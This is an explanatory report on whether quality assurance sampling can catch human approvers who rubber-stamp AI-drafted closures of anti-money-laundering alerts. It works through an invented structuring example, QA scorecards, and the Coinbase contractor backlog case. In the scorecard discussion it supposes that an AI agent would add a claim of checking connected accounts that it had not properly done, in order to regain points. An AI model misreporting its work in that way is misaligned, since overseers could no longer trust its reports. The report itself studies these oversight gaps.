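# Can quality assurance sampling detect rubber-stamped closures of financial crime alerts?

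## How alerts are closed and what a closed file shows

Banks are legally required to monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion, and to report what looks suspicious. Software does most of the monitoring. A monitoring system compares payments and deposits with rules or past patterns, a screening system compares names with sanctions lists, and either one raises an alert when it finds a match. Someone then researches the alert. If the activity still looks suspicious, the alert is escalated to an investigator, and the bank may report the suspected crime to the authorities in a suspicious activity report (SAR). Otherwise the bank closes the alert, which means it decides to end work on it without escalating or reporting it.

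Most alerts are closed. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), which proposes using a large language model to handle anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts, describes monitoring rules that produce alerts in bulk, few of which become cases or suspicious activity reports (SARs), though analysts must still review them and write them up. Hardly anyone outside the bank sees a closed alert, so banks run quality assurance (QA), in which staff who did not close the alerts recheck a sample. Increasingly, an AI agent writes the decision and the reasons, and a person approves them. QA reviewers may therefore be checking closures that someone approved without looking at anything.

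### One alert, worked by an analyst

In an invented example, a small catering company makes four cash deposits at a US bank in twelve days, of $9,200, $8,700, $9,500 and $8,900. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting cash into smaller deposits to avoid that report is an offence known as structuring. The bank's system raises an alert because it has a rule for repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000.

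The alert proves little on its own. Deposits near the threshold do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR, according to answers that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects SARs, issued jointly with four other federal regulators (FinCEN, 2025). A bank must file when the deposits involve $5,000 or more and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer arranged them to escape the reporting rule.

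The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks there, sets out how banks should review alerts in *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023). Before closing an alert, a bank must be satisfied that it can explain the abnormality. Reviewers should consult the customer's profile and any earlier alerts, and approach the customer if the bank's own information is not enough. Internet searches may also help. Reviewers should not accept a thin explanation at face value.

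The analyst opens the profile and learns that the company runs food stalls at summer festivals. She finds similar deposits in the previous July and a similar alert that a colleague closed. She looks up this year's festivals online and finds that the deposits follow the trading days of two of them. She writes three sentences explaining this and closes the alert. The file now holds the alert and the rule that triggered it, the four deposits, her reasons, her name and the time, and perhaps copies of the pages she consulted.

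How much of this a bank must write down depends on where it is. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) publishes the manual that US examiners use to check compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US statute in this area. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* still says that banks should document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, with the specific reason. But a notice at the top refers examiners to the 2025 answers for current guidance, in which FinCEN and the other regulators say no such requirement exists. They add that a short statement is enough in most cases if a bank does choose to record its decision, so a US file can be very thin without breaking any rule.

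HKMA asks for more. It wants enough documentation to show that the review took place, warns banks about clearing alerts with pre-defined answers, and generally expects signs that somebody considered each alert on its own facts. A hundred closures with the same stock sentence give no indication that anyone thought about any of them, but a note about a caterer and two festivals suggests that the writer looked up the festivals. Such a note is evidence of what the analyst did, though weak, because she could have copied last year's note or claimed a search she never ran.

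A US bank normally has 30 days to file a SAR, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. According to the FFIEC, this period starts when a proper review concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the alert appears, so closing an alert sets no filing deadline. If the closure is wrong, meaning that the bank should have escalated or reported the alert, no missed deadline will reveal the mistake, and someone has to re-examine the alert to find it.

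### The same alert, drafted by an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent gets the caterer's alert first. In the design Torres and colleagues propose, the system receives the alert's trigger, the transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's policies, descriptions of known laundering methods, and any available earlier cases. It recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and provides a confidence score, a written rationale, citations to the records behind each major claim, and suggested next steps. A proposed decision with written reasons is a draft. The caterer's draft recommends dismissal and cites the profile, the festivals and last July's deposits. The approver, who must accept, change or reject the draft, accepts it.

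The resulting file has everything the analyst's file had and is probably tidier. The approver adds only a name, a time and a click to reasoning that the agent has already written. HKMA looks for reasons tailored to the particular alert, but these are much weaker evidence of human review here, because the agent always tailors its reasons, whether or not a person reads them.

Good citations don't guarantee a good decision either. In tests on synthetic data, the system that Torres and colleagues built scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations and 0.62 for its decisions to escalate. The second figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the system's escalations that were correct with the share of necessary escalations it made; a perfect score is 1. The two scores measure different things, but a system can evidently cite real records nearly every time and still get a fair number of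 the important decisions wrong. A bank's own system might do better or worse on real customers.

McKinsey, a consultancy that helps banks build these systems, estimates in *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* that one person can typically supervise 20 or more agents. It would reserve manual work for coaching the agents and for the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15 to 20 per cent of the total. The article has no figures on how carefully people review what the agents produce before approving it, but this workload could tempt them to approve it with little scrutiny.

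### Three layers of checking

Banks check this work in three ways, and the names are easy to confuse. In quality control, a team leader or senior analyst reviews work before the alert is closed and sends back what is wrong. QA takes place after closure. An article on the business and legal news site Mondaq compares quality control to looking through a car's windscreen and QA to checking the mirror. Independent testing is an audit of the bank's whole AML programme, which covers much more than closed alerts.

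The differences between quality assurance, quality control and independent testing matter here because each has a different owner, and its reviewers have a different chance of seeing what the approver did, but not everyone distinguishes the terms. A FinCEN order quoted in Sphinx's *AML Quality Assurance*, a software vendor's guide, calls for "quality assurance, quality control, and/or independent testing", which suggests that any of them might be enough.

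Quality control usually belongs to the managers of the team that works the alerts. Regulators sometimes impose it by name. The compliance software company Abrigo quotes a consent order in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Illinois state regulator told a bank with less than $1 billion in assets to set up "satisfactory quality control procedures" over its alert clearing. Where an AI agent writes the draft, the approver is herself a form of quality control, and may be the only human one. (McKinsey also recommends putting a "QA agent" in each group of agents to check that the others have done their tasks properly. Going by when it acts, that is quality control too, only without a person.)

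A compliance team separate from the people who close alerts normally does QA. Unit21, another vendor, defines QA as independent review of a sample to assess whether decisions were correct, consistently applied and adequately documented. Banks differ in how large a sample they take and how they score it. HKMA expects regular, independent review of the quality and consistency of alert clearance, on a scale that suits the bank. According to ACAMS Today, the magazine of a professional body for financial crime specialists, a QA team can be nimbler than a review of the entire programme and go much deeper into alerts and investigations.

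FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* allows internal auditors, outside auditors, consultants or other qualified people to do independent testing, provided they are not involved in the function they test. They should report to the board or to a board committee made up mostly or entirely of outside directors. No rule sets how often testing must take place, but the manual gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. The testers cover the bank's risk assessment, training, record-keeping, computer systems and handling of suspicious activity, so they may spend little time on any single alert closure.

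Independent testing has the strongest basis in US law of the three layers. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that a rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would keep it as one of the four required pillars of an AML programme. The Federal Reserve proposed matching requirements in July, according to the firm's *Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

If the approver does not do her part, then, QA is the next layer with a realistic chance of noticing.

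### Rubber-stamped approval

A rubber-stamped approval is one given without examining the evidence, whether or not the decision is right. For the caterer's alert, the approver would have to open the deposits and the customer profile and check whether the festival story fits them. Reading the draft, even closely, does not count, because the draft is what she is supposed to test. Some cases are borderline, such as when an approver opens the list of deposits but barely glances at it, so any line between examining the evidence and rubber-stamping will be somewhat arbitrary.

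Whether the closure is right is a separate matter. Suppose the caterer's owner also paid $4,000 to $6,000 in cash into a personal account, at other branches, on the same four days. Each day's total now exceeds $10,000, and the bank has good reason to suspect structuring. An agent that retrieved only the company's records would miss these deposits and could recommend dismissal in the same words. The closure would be wrong, even if the owner later turned out to have an innocent explanation, because the bank could have found the deposits in its own data.

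Some closures are harder to judge. FFIEC describes the decision to file a SAR as "an inherently subjective judgment" and asks examiners to focus on the bank's decision-making process. If a bank has an established process and followed it, examiners should not criticise the bank for not filing a SAR unless the failure is significant or comes with evidence of bad faith. A bank whose approvers never look at the evidence would struggle to claim this protection, even if nearly all its closures were right.

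Most alerts come to nothing, so an approver who accepts every recommended dismissal without reviewing it will be right most of the time, perhaps nearly always, and her record could look excellent.

Conduct and correctness combine in four ways. The table assumes that the approver accepts the draft unchanged in every case. (A careful approver would correct some wrong drafts, and the file would then contain the correction.)

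| Did the approver examine the evidence? | Was the closure right? | The file | The bank's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Draft, name, time | Festival takings explain the cash |
| No | Right | No difference | Festival takings explain the cash |
| Yes | Wrong | No difference | More cash in the owner's personal account |
| No | Wrong | No difference | More cash in the owner's personal account |

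For this alert, the file looks the same in all four combinations. Some other wrong drafts contain errors that are visible in the file, such as citing a festival that took place a month after the deposits, so those closures look different from correct ones. Even then, the file doesn't show whether the approver checked the deposits. She could add a comment saying that she had, but that takes a few seconds and she could do it without checking. The bank's software may also keep an activity log of what she opened, for how long, and when she approved, but that log is separate from the file.

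### File review and re-investigation

"QA re-review" can mean two different jobs. In a file review, the re-reviewer reads the recorded reasons and checks them against the procedure. The checks cover whether there is a reason, whether it deals with what set off the alert, and whether someone with the authority to close the alert did so on time. The caterer's file passes in all four rows of the table.

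File review catches some problems. One criterion in the order that Sphinx quotes is whether an alert escalated over pass-through activity, money that arrives in an account and promptly leaves, results in an investigation that addresses that activity. A reader can often tell this from the file alone. But an agent that receives the trigger as one of its inputs should rarely forget to mention it, so such omissions may become rarer without the decisions improving. Unit21 says that a QA team that confirms the notes are complete and then announces a high pass rate "has told you almost nothing about whether your program works". Unit21 sells products in this market and has an interest in saying so, but the point seems right.

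In a re-investigation, the re-reviewer works the alert again from the underlying data. She pulls the caterer's transactions, looks for connected accounts and reaches her own view before comparing it with the draft. She finds the cash in the personal account if she searches more widely than the agent did, but if she starts from the records the draft cites, she may well repeat the agent's search and miss it too. The work takes far longer than reading a file. She also has to judge the closure on what the bank could have known when it closed the alert, or later events will make a reasonable decision look foolish.

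A re-investigation is the better test of the decision, but it is less clear what it can reveal about the approver. A glaring miss might make the re-reviewer suspect that nobody looked, although careful people miss things too, and a correct closure gives her no such hint. It is therefore an open question whether a check limited to the file and the underlying data can tell the four combinations apart.

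## How a bank's QA team samples and scores closed alerts

A bank that closes thousands of alerts a month can re-review only some of them, so what QA finds depends on which alerts the team picks and the criteria it scores them against. Most published advice on both comes from consultants and software vendors with a commercial interest, so it shows what they recommend more reliably than what banks do. Suppose a bank that follows this advice has an AI agent draft a decision on every alert, and its twelve approvers close 4,000 alerts a month in total.

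### Choosing the alerts

The QA team starts with a list of the month's closed alerts, leaving out escalated alerts because an investigator will examine them anyway. A wrongly closed alert is reviewed again only if QA samples it, which is why Sphinx tells banks to sample closures. Sphinx recommends a separate sampling plan for any alerts that software closes without an approver. No sampling plan covers suspicious activity that never raised an alert, because there is no closure to check.

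The team draws three samples from the list, a mix that Unit21's *AML quality assurance checklist* (2024) recommends. A random sample of 200 gives every closed alert the same chance of selection, so the team can use it to estimate how often the bank's closures are incorrect. A risk-weighted sample of 100 favours high-risk customers, large sums and the kinds of alert that matter most in the bank's risk assessment. A targeted sample of 60 focuses on a specific concern, such as a new analyst, a new monitoring rule, or an analyst whose decisions look different from everyone else's.

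The caterer's alert could come up in any of the three. *AML quality control* (Biery, 2024) lists common selection criteria, citing Josh Hawkins, head of the financial crimes investigation unit at Abrigo's advisory arm: the reason for the alert, the customer's occupation or type of business, the amounts, and the source or use of the funds. A business that deposits a lot of cash might well meet one or two of them.

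The team has to report the three results separately. If it finds 6 faulty closures in the random sample (3 per cent), 12 in the risk-weighted sample (12 per cent) and 12 in the targeted sample (20 per cent), the combined rate is 30 in 360, or about 8 per cent. That figure doesn't describe the bank's closures in general or any group of them. Sphinx calls a blended rate of this kind "statistically meaningless". That is a little strong, since a bank that recorded each alert's chance of selection could combine the results properly by weighting them.

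A random draw from the whole list may also miss some approvers. To prevent this, the bank can sample a fixed percentage of each person's closures, an option in Unit21's software. At 5 per cent, the QA team re-reviews 30 alerts from an approver who closes 600 but only 3 from one who closes 60, far too few to learn much about her work.

Unit21 also warns against samples that avoid hard cases. A QA reviewer with a monthly quota and some choice of files has a reason to prefer straightforward closures because they are quick to assess.

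Looking for outliers among approvers has a weakness when an AI agent writes the drafts, because someone who rubber-stamps looks normal if most approvers accept nearly everything. Sphinx suggests watching for analysts who almost never override the agent. That is sensible, but an approver who receives excellent drafts would also have very little to override.

### How many alerts to check

Hawkins gives the most specific published figures. He suggests that a bank might check all of a new employee's alert work during training and soon afterwards, then 5 to 10 per cent once she consistently meets the expected quality. The share might rise again for a while for someone with recent errors. He would check a larger share of full investigations than of alerts, because investigations are more complex. Biery calls all this quality control, but Hawkins wants it done in the month after the work, so it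 is mostly QA in the sense used here. Higher-risk work might need checking every week, and he doesn't want the team to be six to ten months behind.

An article on Mondaq by Ankura, a consultancy that sells quality control software, describes the same pattern without numbers, with smaller samples for the most senior analysts and larger ones for beginners. The figure of 5 per cent turns up often, but Sphinx describes it as a convention with no regulation behind it, and Unit21's view is that a bank unable to explain to an examiner why 5 per cent suits its risks has chosen the wrong number. (A percentage is an odd way to set a sample in any case, because precision depends mainly on how many alerts the team checks.)

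Reducing the checks as people improve makes sense for an analyst who does her own research, because a good score is evidence that she can do the work. But a new approver who accepts every draft is scored on the quality of the drafts, not on her own work. If 97 per cent of them are right, she will score about 97 per cent, so she could meet most quality targets within weeks and qualify for lighter checking.

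Tying the sampling rate to the agent as well would help a little. The bank could treat a new version of the agent like a new employee and go back to checking every closure, much as Unit21 recommends extra checks after a new monitoring rule. But this would test only the agent, and the approver could still sign off on closures without reviewing them carefully.

### What regulators ask for

No US regulator publishes a minimum sample size or a benchmark error rate for AML quality assurance, according to Sphinx. Consistent with this, the FFIEC examination manual gives no percentage even for examiners' own samples. It lists factors that should determine their size, including weaknesses in the monitoring system, the bank's overall risk, earlier findings and recent mergers. The list also includes the quality and extent of review by auditors or other independent parties, so a bank with credible checks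 of its own may face a smaller sample.

Examiners review some of the bank's decisions on whether to file a SAR and judge whether each was reasonable, supported, adequately documented and timely. They also pick customers, obtain two to three months of statements covering each customer's whole relationship with the bank, look for unusual activity, and check whether the monitoring system detected it. Because this re-investigation starts from a customer instead of an alert, it can turn up activity that QA would never see. It might also expose the caterer's other cash, if the bank treats the company's accounts and the owner's personal account as one relationship.

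In Hong Kong, the HKMA also lets each bank decide how much checking to do, but says it should consider factors including its size and business, the complexity of its review process and the number of alerts. It adds that banks can use QA findings to improve their monitoring systems.

In a 2019 statement carried by Mondo Visione, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said its inspectors had found firms dismissing monitoring alerts "without proper justifications" and that it had directed those firms to improve their quality assurance (QA). Waystone's *MAS paper on strengthening AML/CFT name screening practices* reports that a later MAS paper recommended proper records for dismissed alerts and regular checks by a second line of staff. Ripjar's *Singapore AML Update* reports that the MAS paper also stressed risk-focused QA and "four eye checks", in which two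 people verify an alert.

A four-eye check protects against one person's carelessness. When an AI agent drafts a dismissal and a human approver accepts it, the record can look like a four-eye check, even though only one person was involved and she may have approved the dismissal without looking.

Singapore's banks have a common reference for audits, which are independent testing rather than QA. ABS's *Anti-Money Laundering Audit Peer Group (AAPG)* introduces an industry paper that draws on a 2023 survey to set baseline standards for how widely and deeply auditors should test a bank's controls.

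The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Financial Crime Guide* (2025) is non-binding and allows firms to meet their obligations in other ways, so any sampling rate in it would be a suggestion. Finance Magnates' *FCA Finds Nearly One in Three Firms Has No Transaction Monitoring* reports that the FCA surveyed 242 alternative asset managers, and 18 per cent of those that answered had no formal AML quality assurance. These are investment firms, so the figure may not be representative of banks.

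The EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) opened a consultation in June 2026 on draft guidelines for monitoring customers, which apply to both financial and non-financial firms (*Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship*, 2026). *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a summary by the law firm CMS, covers regular testing and explainable systems but gives no sampling rate. CMS expected the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

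The draft would also restrict automatic closure to cases where automated analysis finds nothing suspicious or unusual and no other important sign of risk. A bank might argue that this restriction doesn't apply to its AI agent because a person approves each closure. But if that person approves without reviewing the alert, the closure is effectively automatic.

Banks largely choose their own samples and pass marks, so pass rates from different banks are not comparable. A bank that reports 96 per cent may do better work than one that reports 90 per cent, or it may mark more generously.

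### What counts as an error

A re-reviewer needs to record whether there was an error and what kind. Sphinx sorts errors by how the bank would fix them. It treats a missed SAR as critical and separates it from thin evidence behind a defensible decision, poor records, missed deadlines, and faults in a rule, threshold, data feed or procedure, for which no analyst is to blame. Reasoning that fails to address the alert should have its own category, because a file can contain plenty of evidence that is irrelevant to the alert.

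| Error | What it could look like on the caterer's alert | Where a re-reviewer would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | The bank dismisses the alert although the owner's other cash suggests structuring | The underlying data |
| Incomplete evidence | The festivals do explain the cash, but nobody searched for connected accounts | The file, if it lists the searches |
| Reasoning that does not address the alert | The note establishes that the company is genuine and ignores the deposits | The file |
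| Poor documentation | The note says only that the activity is not suspicious | The file |
| Lateness | The closure comes after the bank's own deadline | The recorded times |
| Fault in a rule or data feed | The monitoring system receives deposits from only some branches | The bank's original records |

The same inadequate search can lead to a wrong decision or to a correct one with incomplete evidence. If the agent searches only the company's account before dismissing an alert, the dismissal is wrong if the owner has been depositing cash elsewhere, and correct but poorly supported if he hasn't. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so a QA team that counts only wrong decisions will miss most of these poor searches. Counting incomplete evidence catches more of them. But in an AI-drafted closure, the poor search is the agent's, and the approver may have looked further without recording it.

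The last problem in the table, a faulty data feed, is the hardest to find by re-reviewing alerts. Even a re-investigation will miss it if the re-reviewer uses the same feed, and customers whose deposits never reached the system may have no alert to sample. Sphinx gives the example of a faulty spreadsheet at UBS Financial Services, which analyst-level QA could not have caught.

### Weights and pass marks

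Unit21 recommends a weighted score instead of a plain pass or fail, so that a missed escalation lowers the score more than a typing error does. Ankura's article also describes weighted questions. Poorly chosen weights can let a wrong decision pass. Suppose a scorecard has five lines worth 20 points each, for the decision, the evidence, the reasoning, the record and the timing, and the pass mark is 80. If an analyst closes an alert that should have led to a SAR but gets full marks on the other four lines, the closure scores 80 and passes.

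A bank can prevent this by giving the decision more points, or by failing any closure with a wrong decision whatever its total. The second option is simpler and harder to game. The Federal Reserve's proposed programme rule would also take severity into account, directing supervision towards "significant or systemic" failures and away from "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, Morrison Foerster reports. Under such a rule, a bank would gain little from a QA programme that mostly catches minor errors such as missing dates.

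### Scoring the caterer's closure

The invented bank gives the decision 40 of 100 points, sets the pass mark at 85 and automatically fails any closure with a wrong decision. Its re-reviewer scores the caterer's AI-drafted closure, using the version in which the owner has also been paying cash into a personal account. The draft doesn't mention those payments. The approver accepted it and added "Reviewed, agree with recommendation."

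| Line and maximum points | Score from file review | Score from re-investigation | What the line tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision (40) | 40 | 0 | The draft, and whether the approver corrected it |
| Enough evidence, including connected accounts (20) | 10 | 10 | The agent's search |
| Reasons address the alert (15) | 15 | 15 | The draft |
| A stranger could follow the record (10) | 10 | 10 | The draft |
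| Closed on time (5) | 5 | 5 | The speed of the agent and the approver |
| Closed by someone with authority (5) | 5 | 5 | The bank's access controls |
| Approver left a comment (5) | 5 | 5 | Whether she typed something |
| Total | 90: pass | 50: fail | |

The file review passes a closure that the re-investigation fails. The 10 points missing for evidence might prompt the re-reviewer to look for the owner's accounts. But an agent would probably recover those points by adding a sentence saying it had checked connected accounts, even if it had searched poorly.

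The first four lines, worth 85 points, are mainly about the draft. Only the decision line depends much on what the approver did. Because the draft was wrong, a low score on that line shows that she failed to correct it, but not whether she examined the evidence. The full 40 points for a correct closure wouldn't show that either.

The other 15 points are for how she handles the closure, and she can earn all of them without looking at any of the deposits. Rubber-stamping might even help her close on time.

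A bank could add a line that does test the approver by asking her to record one relevant fact that is in the data but not in the draft, such as which branch took the largest deposit. The re-reviewer could check the answer in a minute, and a correct one would be decent evidence that the approver had opened the transactions, though not that she had thought about them. After a few weeks, she might also learn to open the record, copy a branch name and move on, or ask another AI tool to do it.

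Examiners have a more direct method for checking account officers, the employees who look after customers. When examiners find unusual transactions, FFIEC has them discuss these with management and determine whether the account officer shows knowledge of both the customer and the transactions. A QA team could question approvers in a similar way, but it would have to ask soon after the approval and before the approver could reopen the file. After a month, even a conscientious approver would have forgotten most of her alerts, so failing to remember one wouldn't prove that she had rubber-stamped it.

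### Getting re-reviewers to agree

Two people can score the same closure differently. On the caterer's alert, one re-reviewer gives full marks for the reasoning because the festivals explain the cash. Another deducts points because the draft doesn't address why all four deposits were under $10,000. Both scores are reasonable, and the bank's scorecard doesn't specify which is correct.

Sphinx recommends regular calibration sessions in which all the re-reviewers score the same files, and the bank measures how far their scores differ and rewrites the criteria where they disagree. Sphinx says the sessions usually trace the disagreement to an ambiguous scorecard, but it gives no data. Without calibration, a rising error rate might only mean that a stricter re-reviewer has joined the team.

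A calibration set needs a good number of difficult and faulty files, because high agreement on a typical month's closures is weak evidence that anyone is applying the criteria. Two re-reviewers who each passed 95 per cent of files at random, without reading them, would on average both pass 90.25 per cent of the files and both fail 0.25 per cent, so they would agree on 90.5 per cent.

Sphinx proposes that reviewers re-investigate some alerts blind, with the original decision hidden. This matters more when the original decision came with fluent reasons, which can lead a second reviewer to repeat the agent's search. Sphinx acknowledges that blind re-investigation is expensive but considers it the only support for claims about how many alerts a bank wrongly closes.

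Re-reviewers also need time and some independence from the work they check. Biery describes a 2021 enforcement action in which a bank paid $8 million. The bank had three analysts who each handled an average of 100 alerts a day and were also supposed to check one another's work. In an eight-hour day, that allows less than five minutes per alert, before any checking. FinCEN found that they "often did not review supporting documents" such as deposit slips and cheque images, although these were readily available. The closures came close to rubber-stamping with no AI involved, and the analysts checking them had the same workload and the same temptation to skip the documents.

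### Disputes, feedback and reports

Re-reviewers make mistakes, so an approver should have a chance to contest a failing score. FFIEC expects a bank that decides on SARs by committee to have a clear process for resolving differences of opinion, and such a process suits QA too. At the invented bank, the approver has five working days to reply, and a senior investigator from outside both teams settles the dispute.

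This makes the verdict on the closure fairer, but it may hide how the approver reached her decision. If she approved the draft without opening the deposits, she can open them now and write a thoughtful defence. The senior investigator may reasonably accept that defence, even though the approver put it together three weeks after she approved the draft.

Confirmed errors then go to whoever can fix them. Ankura's article emphasises training for analysts. Unit21 complains that findings about a bad monitoring rule often end up in a report that nobody acts on, because changing the rule requires a request to the engineers. If an AI agent drafted the closure, the bank can also fix the agent. The invented bank could tell its approver to check connected accounts, but making the agent search them every time would do more good.

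That repair also raises the approver's scores, whether or not she has changed how she works, because the agent's drafts improve once it finds the owner's account by itself. QA caught her one missed correction only because the agent had made a mistake. As the agent makes fewer mistakes, QA has fewer chances to check whether she corrects them.

Finally, the team reports to the compliance officers and the board. Unit21 advises breaking the scores down by analyst, alert type and rule, because a steady 94 per cent can hide one rule that regularly produces wrong decisions. A bank that uses an AI agent would also want the scores broken down by version of the agent. A board that saw only the overall pass rate for the caterer's month would learn roughly how good the drafts were, but very little about the twelve people who approved them.

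### When the file gets thinner

How much a QA team can score depends partly on what the bank documents. Under the October 2025 answers from FinCEN and the other US regulators, a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a SAR. FinCEN had encouraged such records in 2006 but did not require them. If a bank does keep one, it needs only as much detail as the bank's own policies and controls require, although a complex investigation may call for more explanation.

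The answers concern decisions not to file a SAR, and an analyst may close a weak alert before anyone considers filing one. But the regulators are unlikely to expect more paperwork for a weak alert than for a serious one that ended without a report, so a bank could reasonably apply the same approach to both.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the FAQ answers as a way to reduce the burden of SAR work without making the reports less useful to law enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. That purpose is sensible, because an analyst who saves ten minutes on writing could spend them on the customer's transactions.

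Thinner records seriously weaken a file review. If the bank's procedure cuts the required note from a paragraph to a sentence, a one-sentence note gets full marks, and the pass rate could rise with no improvement in the decisions. Hawkins would object to the thinnest notes because he wants a re-reviewer to be able to pick up an alert a month later and see why the analyst cleared it. The re-reviewer can't do that if the note records only that the analyst found nothing suspicious.

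Missing detail matters less in a re-investigation, because the transactions are still in the bank's systems and the re-reviewer can still find the owner's cash. But she may no longer be able to tell which accounts the analyst searched or what the customer said on the phone, which makes it hard to distinguish a poor search from a good search that was poorly documented. She may also judge the analyst too harshly if the missing detail would have explained the closure.

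An AI agent can write four paragraphs as easily as one, so AI-drafted files may stay long while analysts' notes get shorter. On the invented bank's scorecard, an AI draft that nobody checked could then score higher for its written record than a one-line note by an analyst who had reviewed every deposit.

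## Coinbase's alert backlog, where sampling found mass failure

In 2022 an audit firm sampled alerts that contractors had closed for Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency trading platform, and more than half of the sampled alerts failed. The figures come from the January 2023 *Consent Order* of the New York State Department of Financial Services, the state financial regulator, which had licensed Coinbase in 2017. In this settlement, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on its compliance programme.

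### How the backlog grew and then vanished

Coinbase's business outgrew its compliance staff. Fifteen times as many customers signed up in May 2021 as in January 2020, and by November 2021 monthly transactions had risen to twenty-five times their January 2020 level. The added transactions generated more alerts, and by the end of 2021 more than 100,000 were waiting for review, many of them months old.

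Coinbase told the New York State Department of Financial Services that it could clear the backlog by the end of February 2022. It hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" what remained. According to the department, the training Coinbase gave them in January and February did not suit a workforce of that size, and Coinbase did not adequately track who attended. The firms that supplied the contractors also had to check the work, but they did not always meet Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing their checks.

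By March, Coinbase's QA reviews had found serious problems in some of the contractors' work. In April, Coinbase told the department that it had resolved the backlog.

The April report may have been literally true, because a backlog is a count of open alerts, and a contractor who closes an alert unread reduces it as much as one who reviews the alert carefully. The order does not establish whether the people who sent the report knew what QA had found in March. But Coinbase did not tell the department about the problems until July, even though a February agreement between the two had put the company's compliance work under an independent monitor.

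### What the outside auditors found

In May, Coinbase hired the audit firm to check three contractors (A, B and C in the table), which had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. The contractors must have been firms rather than individuals, since one cleared about 41,000 alerts in a few months. In July, the auditors reported that more than half of the alerts in their sample had failed.

| Firm | Alerts cleared | Failure rate in a sample of one kind of alert | Coinbase's response |
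|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 11,000 | 96 per cent of 186 alerts | Decided in July 2022 to re-review them all |
| B | About 41,000 | 73 per cent, sample size not published | Decided in August 2022 to re-review them all |
| C | About 21,000, by subtraction | Not published | No re-review mentioned |

Coinbase therefore went back over about 52,000 of the 73,000 alerts, or 71 per cent. It decided to redo B's alerts after discussions with the independent monitor. By the time of the settlement, it had finished a first-level re-review of both sets.

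These figures are consistent with C's work being quite good or nearly as bad as B's. If A's and B's published rates applied to all the alerts those two firms cleared, they would account for roughly 40,500 failures. That is 55 per cent of the 73,000, so more than half could have failed even if C had made no mistakes.

White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, a law firm's summary of the case, reports that over half of the 73,000 alerts failed the check. The auditors looked only at a sample, so the summary's figure is an extrapolation. It is fair if the sample represented all three firms' work in the right proportions, but the published findings don't show whether it did.

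The result also does not describe the whole backlog, because the sample was targeted. Coinbase sent the auditors to these three firms because its own reviews had already found problems. The other contractors may have done much better.

### How much 186 alerts can show

A's 96 per cent comes from only 186 alerts, which may sound like too few to condemn 11,000. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the sample's. The percentage is rounded, so the number of failures must have been 178 or 179. One standard method, the Wilson interval, works well for rates close to 0 or 100 per cent:

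(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of the sample that failed, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With 179 failures the interval runs from 92.4 to 98.2 per cent, and with 178 it runs from 91.7 to 97.8 per cent. So the true failure rate for this kind of alert at firm A was probably between about 92 and 98 per cent. (If auditors drew many such samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.)

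Even the bottom of that range is terrible, so a larger sample would not have changed what Coinbase had to do. If all 11,000 of A's alerts had been of this kind, the auditors would have checked fewer than 2 per cent of them, well below the 5 per cent that many banks check by convention.

The calculation assumes that the auditors drew the 186 alerts at random, but the order doesn't describe how they chose them. If they favoured alerts that looked bad, the true rate would be lower. If most of the alerts came from a few of A's analysts, the estimate would be much less precise for the rest of the firm than for those analysts. The interval also covers only one kind of alert, and A may have handled other kinds better, so multiplying 96 per cent by 11,000 wouldn't reliably give the number of A's failures.

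These figures also don't support ranking the firms. Each firm's rate comes from one kind of alert, possibly not the same kind, and B's alerts may have been easier.

### Why the samples worked

The failures were mostly so common that almost any sample would have found them. Suppose Coinbase had pulled ten random alerts from each firm in the first weeks of January. If 5 per cent of a firm's closures were faulty, a sample of ten would contain five or more failures about once in 16,000 tries. At Firm B's rate of 73 per cent, it would do so about 97 times in 100. Ten alerts would have given Coinbase enough reason to stop the work and find out what was wrong, months before the auditors arrived. Rare errors are much harder to detect by sampling, because a small sample may easily contain none.

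The failures must also have been visible to the auditors. The order says only that they reviewed the work and checked its quality, so they may have done file reviews or re-investigations. Either method could catch a contractor who did no research and had to write her own reasons for closure, because she would have little to write or would have to invent something that the transactions might contradict. In a file review, the same auditors might have passed many AI-drafted closures that nobody had checked, because the AI agent supplies the reasons.

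Finally, the result was useful because Coinbase could trace each alert to the firm that had cleared it. If, for example, A had cleared 11,000 of 100,000 alerts with a failure rate of 96 per cent, and everyone else's rate was 5 per cent, the rate for the whole backlog would be about 15 per cent. That could be mistaken for the work of a mediocre team in need of more training. Only a breakdown by firm would show that A's work was almost worthless, and let Coinbase redo 11,000 alerts instead of 100,000.

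### Failed checks and missed crimes

The order does not define a failed check, which could be anything from a wrong closure to a sound decision with a missing record. The published rates do not separate these errors, so a 96 per cent failure rate does not mean that A wrongly closed 96 per cent of those alerts.

The department found suspicious conduct in the backlog that Coinbase should have caught sooner, including possible money laundering, possible drug trafficking and activity that might involve child sexual abuse material. It attributed these failures to the backlog but did not say how many, if any, came from alerts that a contractor had reviewed and closed. It also found that Coinbase had filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after first learning of the activity.

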